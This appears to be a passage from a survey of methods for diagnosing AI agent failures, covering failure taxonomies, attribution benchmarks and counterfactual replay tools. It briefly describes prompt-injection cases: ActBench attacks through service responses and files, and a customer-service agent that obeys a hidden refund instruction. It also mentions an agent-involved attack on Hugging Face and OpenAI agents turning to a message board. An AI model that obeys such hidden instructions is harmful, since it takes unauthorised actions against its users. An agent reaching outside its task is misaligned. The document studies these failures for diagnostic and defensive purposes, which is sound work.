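MAST, a 2025 taxonomy, lists 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, including poor system design and breakdowns in coordination as well as mistakes by single agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say its creators derived the list from 150 traces, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes it as covering more than 1,600 traces.

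Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied what happens as tasks get longer. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so repeating a failed step does not make a task count as longer. Buying headphones for under $200 on a website, for example, takes at least eight actions. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. On their benchmark, HORIZON, they collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

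Agents succeeded less often as tasks got longer. Some decline is expected because longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes ten steps without error about 90 percent of the time, and a hundred steps only about 37 percent of the time. But the types of failure also changed, with planning and memory problems becoming dominant in longer tasks. Wang and colleagues use seven overlapping categories of failure: problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, accumulated earlier errors, memory limits and forgotten constraints.

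A language model assigned most of the labels. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with those of human experts on 40 runs using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.61 among the experts and 0.84 between the model and the experts. This is good evidence that the model labels traces much as people do, but people can also be wrong about what caused a failure. Wang and colleagues can conclude that greater task length caused more failures because they varied the length directly, although their explanation of why it did so depends on the labels.

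Traces can also show what agents do, whether or not they fail. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a vocabulary of 10 actions, such as planning and retrieving, divided into 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. In samples of 100 traces from each of two programming agents, carrying out actions made up 29.5 percent of SWE-Agent's labelled behaviour and 17.3 percent of HyperAgent's. Gao and colleagues suggest that differences in workflow and in the sampled problems may explain this gap. A shared vocabulary makes such differences easy to notice, but finding their causes takes further investigation.

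### Looking for the decisive step

A developer usually wants to know which agent went wrong in a particular run, and when. Finding this out is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark for it called Who&When, with 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define a *decisive error* by a counterfactual. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(*i*,*t*) be the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected. The action is a decisive error if

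*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ^(*i*,*t*)) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the answer.

Nobody ran the corrected versions, however. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and judging which correction would have made each run succeed. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled these by discussion. The best automated results in 2025 matched the experts' choice of agent in 53.5 percent of cases and their choice of step in only 14.2 percent.

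The low score partly reflects the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the labelled step from 6 to 24 percent on the hand-built systems in Who&When by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the experts' guidelines. They then reviewed 29 of the cases and found the expert label doubtful in 14. GPT-4o's accuracy was 44 percent on the other 15 cases and 24 percent on the doubtful ones. The newer GPT-5 scored 53 and 7 percent. In seven of the doubtful cases, the researchers could find no clear error at the labelled step. In others, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake, or one agent had given a bad instruction and another had carried it out badly.

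The definition is also loose, because Zhang and colleagues allow the actions after the correction to change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make even a harmless early slip decisive, since a run in which everything afterwards goes right will succeed. An engineer is more likely to want to know whether the same agents, with their usual weaknesses, would have succeeded after the correction, and finding that out requires running them.

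### Why a label is not a cause

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, half of them hard. It fails on 80 percent of the hard tasks and 20 percent of the easy ones. It also loses track of some detail on 60 percent of the hard tasks and 10 percent of the easy ones, but always recovers, so this never affects the result. Someone who reads the traces will find lost details in 50 percent of the failed runs and 20 percent of the successful ones. Lost details are 2.5 times as common in failed runs only because hard tasks make both lost details and failure more likely.

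Chaduvula and colleagues report a similar pattern from a real agent. They had GPT-5 check 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent against six criteria, without telling it which runs had succeeded. The agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones, or 2.7 times as often. They say this problem reduced the probability of success by 49 percent, but the figure only compares runs that had the problem with runs that did not, so it doesn't show that the problem caused the failures. The sample is also small. The percentages imply 19 failed and 31 successful runs, though the paper gives 22 and 28 elsewhere.

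Another of the six labels, incorrect tool use, applied to 45 percent of successful runs but only 32 percent of failed ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the label picks up minor mistakes, perhaps by agents attempting more complex tool use, and do not conclude that misusing tools helps. Their explanation is plausible, but the label for lost state deserves the same caution, even though its result was the expected one.

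The same paper compares reading traces with *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. It applies SHAP, a feature attribution method, to a simple statistical model trained to predict success from the six labels. The scores indicated which labels were associated with failure across all runs, but the labelled traces were more useful for finding what had gone wrong in a single run, which the scores did not show. Because SHAP was applied only to the statistical model, the comparison provides little evidence about what attribution could reveal about the agent's network. Neither method tested whether a labelled problem had caused a failure.

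Large samples do not remove the difficulty. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs that tests whether hidden malicious content can make agents act unsafely. Of the successful attacks, 84.9 percent reached the agent through an online service's response, but the benchmark's designers had put the attack there in 84.6 percent of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjustment for the kind of attack and behaviour, the odds of success for attacks through online services were 1.15 times those for attacks through local files, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore don't show which route is more dangerous.

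### Counterfactual replay

*Counterfactual replay* tests a proposed cause by rerunning part of the system. It works as follows:

1. State the claim precisely, for example that the travel agent booked the wrong week because a message gave the wrong date.
2. Restore the run to the moment before the agent acted on the message. This means restoring the text that the agent can see, the files and databases it works on, and hidden parts of the running program, such as its random-number generator.
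3. Continue from there without changing anything, to check that the restored copy behaves like the original.
4. Change one thing, in this case the date.
5. Run the system forward many times with the change and many times without it, because the sampler's random draws can produce a different outcome each time.
6. Compare how often the two versions fail.

If *x* is the restored state of the environment and program, *h* the history the agent sees and *h*′ the edited history, the effect of the edit is

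Pr(failure | *x*, *h*) − Pr(failure | *x*, *h*′).

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit to the history:

- *Healed history* repairs an error or substitutes a record without errors.
- A *provenance swap* keeps the text identical but attributes it to a different source, as in the experiment with role labels.
- A *placebo* or length-matched history substitutes inert or idealised text of the same length, as in the trust game with invented rounds of cooperation.
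- *Counterfactual injection* inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

Correcting an error and replaying the failed run tests whether the failure depended on that error. Injecting the same error into a successful run tests whether it is enough to cause failure. If an error does damage only in combination with something else, correcting it can prevent the failure even though injecting it may not cause one.

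### A worked example

A traveller's conference starts on 4 May. During planning, the budget agent writes that it starts on 14 May, and the travel agent books the wrong week. An engineer suspects that the message caused the error, restores the run to the point just after it was sent, and continues the run 60 times with each of three versions of the message. The numbers in this example are invented.

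| Message that the travel agent reads | Failed runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 14 May | 54 of 60 | 90 percent |
| Reworded at the same length, still with 14 May | 51 of 60 | 85 percent |
| Corrected to 4 May | 18 of 60 | 30 percent |

Compared with the original, the correction lowers the failure rate by 60 points. But any edit might disturb the agent a little, so the fairer comparison is with the reworded message, which gives 55 points. The standard error of this difference is

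√(0.85 × 0.15/60 + 0.30 × 0.70/60) = 0.075,

so the 95 percent interval is 55 ± 1.96 × 7.5, or about 40 to 70 points. The wrong date clearly matters. The difference between the original and the reworded message is only 5 points, with an interval from about −7 to 17, so the rewording may have had no effect at all.

The 18 failures after the correction must have other causes, which the engineer can look for in the same way. But if she tests forty messages, about two will appear to matter just by chance at this level of confidence, so she should repeat the test on any promising message with fresh runs.

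Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a stored note also gives the date as 14 May, and either the message or the note is enough to mislead the travel agent. Correcting only one of them would not prevent the failure, so the engineer would have to correct both to discover that the wrong date caused it.

The content of the correction also matters. If the engineer writes "The conference starts on 4 May, so book flight 212", the run may succeed because she has done the agent's work for it. The same sentence inserted at almost any earlier step might also have saved the run, so she would learn little about the original message from that success.

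### Checking the restored copy

The comparison depends on how accurately the state is restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points partway through tasks and restored five copies of each. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference would come from the environment. They used hashes to confirm that the copies were identical to the saved snapshots.

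The five copies behaved identically in all 24 states. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

The snapshots had left out the state of the random-number generator that the environment uses to decide which tool calls fail. The generator produces a fixed sequence from a given starting value, or seed. The original run had used up part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot. The copies started again at the beginning, so they met the same failures as one another but not as the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the sequence, every copy matched the original run.

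An engineer who checked only that the copies agreed would have trusted them. Checking the final results would not have helped either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and so always reached the same result. The reliable check was to compare a restored copy with the continuation of the original run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating every recorded action from the start. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying old database files back into place had no effect and gave no error message, because the program kept using the version in its memory.

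How exact a replay must be depends on the claim. Estimating that a wrong date raises the failure rate by 55 points only requires the restored runs to behave like the original on average. Different random tool failures would add noise to all three versions of the message alike. But a claim that this particular run would have succeeded with the right date requires the original random draws. A database left in a later state could invalidate either claim, since every continuation would start from the wrong state. Because the test did not use a language model, it is still unknown how often such restoration faults change what real agents do.

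### What replay tools have been tested against

Few researchers restore a running system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI agents classify summaries of 41 papers on agent failures. One agent found one paper that described restoring a working intermediate state and continuing the same agent from it, and the other found three. The papers were a convenience sample, so these counts are only a rough guide. Qi and colleagues divide failure attribution methods into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal-inference methods. Tools that intervene on runs belong in the causal-inference group.

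#### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) considers a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey and then issues the refund. The refund does the damage, but the agent had decided to issue it in an earlier step. To find which step settled the outcome, Shah's tool returns to each one and reruns the agent from there many times, letting the model choose again from the same input. It can also force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

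Letting the model choose again at an early step also changes every later choice. A harmless early step can therefore appear to matter because the decisive step comes after it. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which choosing again changes the outcome by a statistically clear amount. If starting over from either the reading or the decision prevents 60 percent of refunds, and starting over from the refund prevents none, the decision is the step to pick.

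This approach can't identify the responsible step when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the model always obeys the hidden instruction, choosing again never helps. The engineer would then have to edit the message, which the tool also allows.

When two steps cause a failure together, the tool divides the responsibility with Shapley values, applied here to steps of one run and not to components of the system. For a set of steps *S*, *v*(*S*) is the probability of failure when those steps stay as they were and the model chooses again at all the others. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The stated total effect of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the model chooses again, so

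*v*(neither step kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, *v*(one step kept) = 0.3, *v*(both kept) = 1.

Each step's share is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second:

½[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

The two shares add up to 0.91, the full difference between 1 and 0.09. Testing the steps one at a time gives 0.91 for the first step, because choosing again there also changes the second step. It gives 0.70 for the second. These add up to 1.61, which counts some of the effect twice. Shah's tool estimated the shares as 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct values.

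That test used an artificial system with a known answer, as did Shah's other test, in which the tool correctly found the decisive step among three. Both tests are good checks of the calculations, but they do not establish how well the tool finds causes in real agents, whose own tools may take irreversible actions. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, so a replay never issues a real refund.

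#### CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the steps responsible for failed runs on benchmarks of mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. A language model writes three corrected versions of each step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43 percent.

The evidence for these repairs varies. For programming, the researchers ran the corrected code against tests. For web search and medical browsing, they had a language model predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded, instead of replaying it. They checked 30 repairs from each of these two benchmarks by hand and judged about 91 and 86 percent correct, respectively. The paper is inconsistent about whether the mathematics repairs were run or their outcomes were predicted.

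The prompts asking for corrections included the right answer to the task, along with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance on the web-search benchmark by 21 percentage points, and the full method had repaired only 21.9 percent of failures there. Some of those repairs may therefore have worked because the answer leaked into the corrected step, regardless of which step was corrected.

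A correction can also appear to work by luck. If trying again from some step would succeed one time in five, then at least one of three attempts will succeed 49 percent of the time, even if the corrections do nothing. Rerunning from the same step without corrections would show how often this happens, but the scoring rule doesn't include that comparison. A method can also repair a run without explaining why it failed. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that had the model revise its whole answer repaired 80 percent of failures without identifying a responsible step, while CausalFlow repaired 41 percent.

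#### DoVer

Ma and colleagues apply replay to groups of agents in which one plans and instructs the others. Their tool, DoVer, splits a failed run into separate attempts, proposes a faulty step in each, and edits either the plan or an instruction at that step. It then restores a checkpoint and runs forward three times. The proposed explanation counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit in most runs but made little progress. If the agents did not follow the edit, the test is usually inconclusive.

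| Source of the tasks | Attempts tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, web tasks | 72 | 15 percent | 4 percent | 14 percent | 67 percent |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16 percent | 5 percent | 21 percent | 58 percent |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35 percent | 13 percent | 24 percent | 29 percent |

The refutations are valuable because someone who read only the trace might have accepted those explanations. In one case, the proposed fault was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. When the edit told it to open the file, it did so, and the run failed again.

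Some inconclusive tests were also informative, because they exposed gaps in the agent's tools that better instructions alone could not fix. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article, but its browser had no command for this. The agent also could not read PDF files. After Ma and colleagues fixed both problems, DoVer's edits solved three previously inconclusive cases.

Three runs is a small sample. If an unedited rerun would succeed one time in five, an edit with no effect would still pass DoVer's test about 10 percent of the time. That is much lower than the 49 percent it would be if one success in three were enough to pass, but it is not small compared with validation rates of 15 or 16 percent. Language models also judged whether the agents had followed each edit and how much progress they had made.

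#### Who&When Pro

Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark that shares some creators with Who&When. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, the researchers replay the beginning of a recorded run exactly, inject one error and let the run continue. They have produced 12,326 labels this way. Each label identifies the cause by recording where the researchers put the error, so it doesn't depend on experts' opinions about what would have happened.

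This makes it a much more reliable test for methods that read traces. But a method that finds inserted errors may do worse on natural ones, which can be subtler or spread over several agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that there are no reported measurements of how often restored runs match the originals for this benchmark or any of the three replay tools.

### What replay cannot reach

A customer using a hosted model cannot control how the provider batches requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model. They could compare four pairs of answers, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with Thinking Machines Lab's findings about batch sizes. An engineer can still compare averages for the edited and unedited versions, and should alternate between the two so that any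 change the provider makes during the experiment affects both.

If the model is no longer available, a substitute can suggest what to look for. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses an open model, without access to the model that acted, to trace things such as which policy an action was based on or where a value in the action came from. It treats the results as proposals because the two models may respond to different parts of the same text.

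A replay cannot return a live user to the moment before they read a message. A language model can play the user instead, but the result depends on how well the model imitates that person. Companies can also run an A/B test on future users, which can show whether a change in the system affects people in general but not why one past conversation went wrong.

Running a population of 1,000 agents for 50 steps takes 50,000 model calls, so three versions with 60 continuations each would take nine million. Researchers can replace the agents with recorded response functions, as in the naming game, but they have to show that the recorded responses include everything that matters.

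The attack on Hugging Face involved another company's servers, hundreds of agents and a model that OpenAI later deactivated, so investigators cannot rerun the whole event 60 times. They can rebuild parts of it and test a single agent's response to the recorded messages.

### Predicting cases nobody has seen

When replay isn't feasible, researchers can develop an explanation from some groups, networks or scaffolds and test it on new ones. They write down what the explanation predicts before running the new systems, because a flexible explanation can be made to fit almost any result afterwards.

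Suppose groups of 24 agents settle on booking site A 85 percent of the time and on site B otherwise. One explanation is that agents lean slightly towards A, but chance choices in the first round sometimes tip a small group towards B. Chance matters less in larger groups, so this explanation predicts that A will win more often there, say in 97 percent of groups of 100. A second explanation is that the scaffold sends the whole group a faulty list without site A in 15 percent of runs, whatever the size of the group. It predicts that A will still win 85 percent of the time. If A wins in 39 of 40 new groups of 100, that is evidence against the second explanation, because a result at least that high would have only about a 1 percent chance if it were true.

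The new group size is a useful test because the two explanations predict different results for it. They fit the original groups of 24 equally well, so more groups of that size would not have helped distinguish them. A good test should also include a simple forecast for comparison, such as "the same as last time", because an elaborate explanation that predicts no better adds little.

Changing which agents interact can test an explanation just as well. A forecast based only on fully mixed GPT groups, where "she" usually beat "he", would have failed in large groups where each agent had four partners.

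Changing the scaffold tests whether an explanation credits the model with something that depends on the software around it. For example, someone who had seen GPT-6 Astra only in ARC Prize's Standard harness might have predicted a large gain from extra reasoning effort in any harness. The Provider Adapter results would have refuted that prediction.

An explanation can predict correctly and still be wrong about the cause, so the new cases should include deliberate changes, such as removing a tool or rewiring a network. An explanation also warrants less trust the more the new cases differ from the old ones. If it has worked for groups of 24 and 100, it warrants some trust at 200 but much less at 100,000, where new effects may appear.

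Investigators can test an explanation of a one-time event by predicting what unread records will show. If impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to use the message board, agents with solvable tasks should have used it less often than agents with impossible tasks that worked equally long. METR's transcripts cover only agents that had contact with the board, so checking this would also require the records of agents that never found it. Investigators could write down the difference they expect before opening those records. A close match would support the explanation, though the agents with impossible tasks might also differ from the others in ways that only a new experiment could rule out as the cause.
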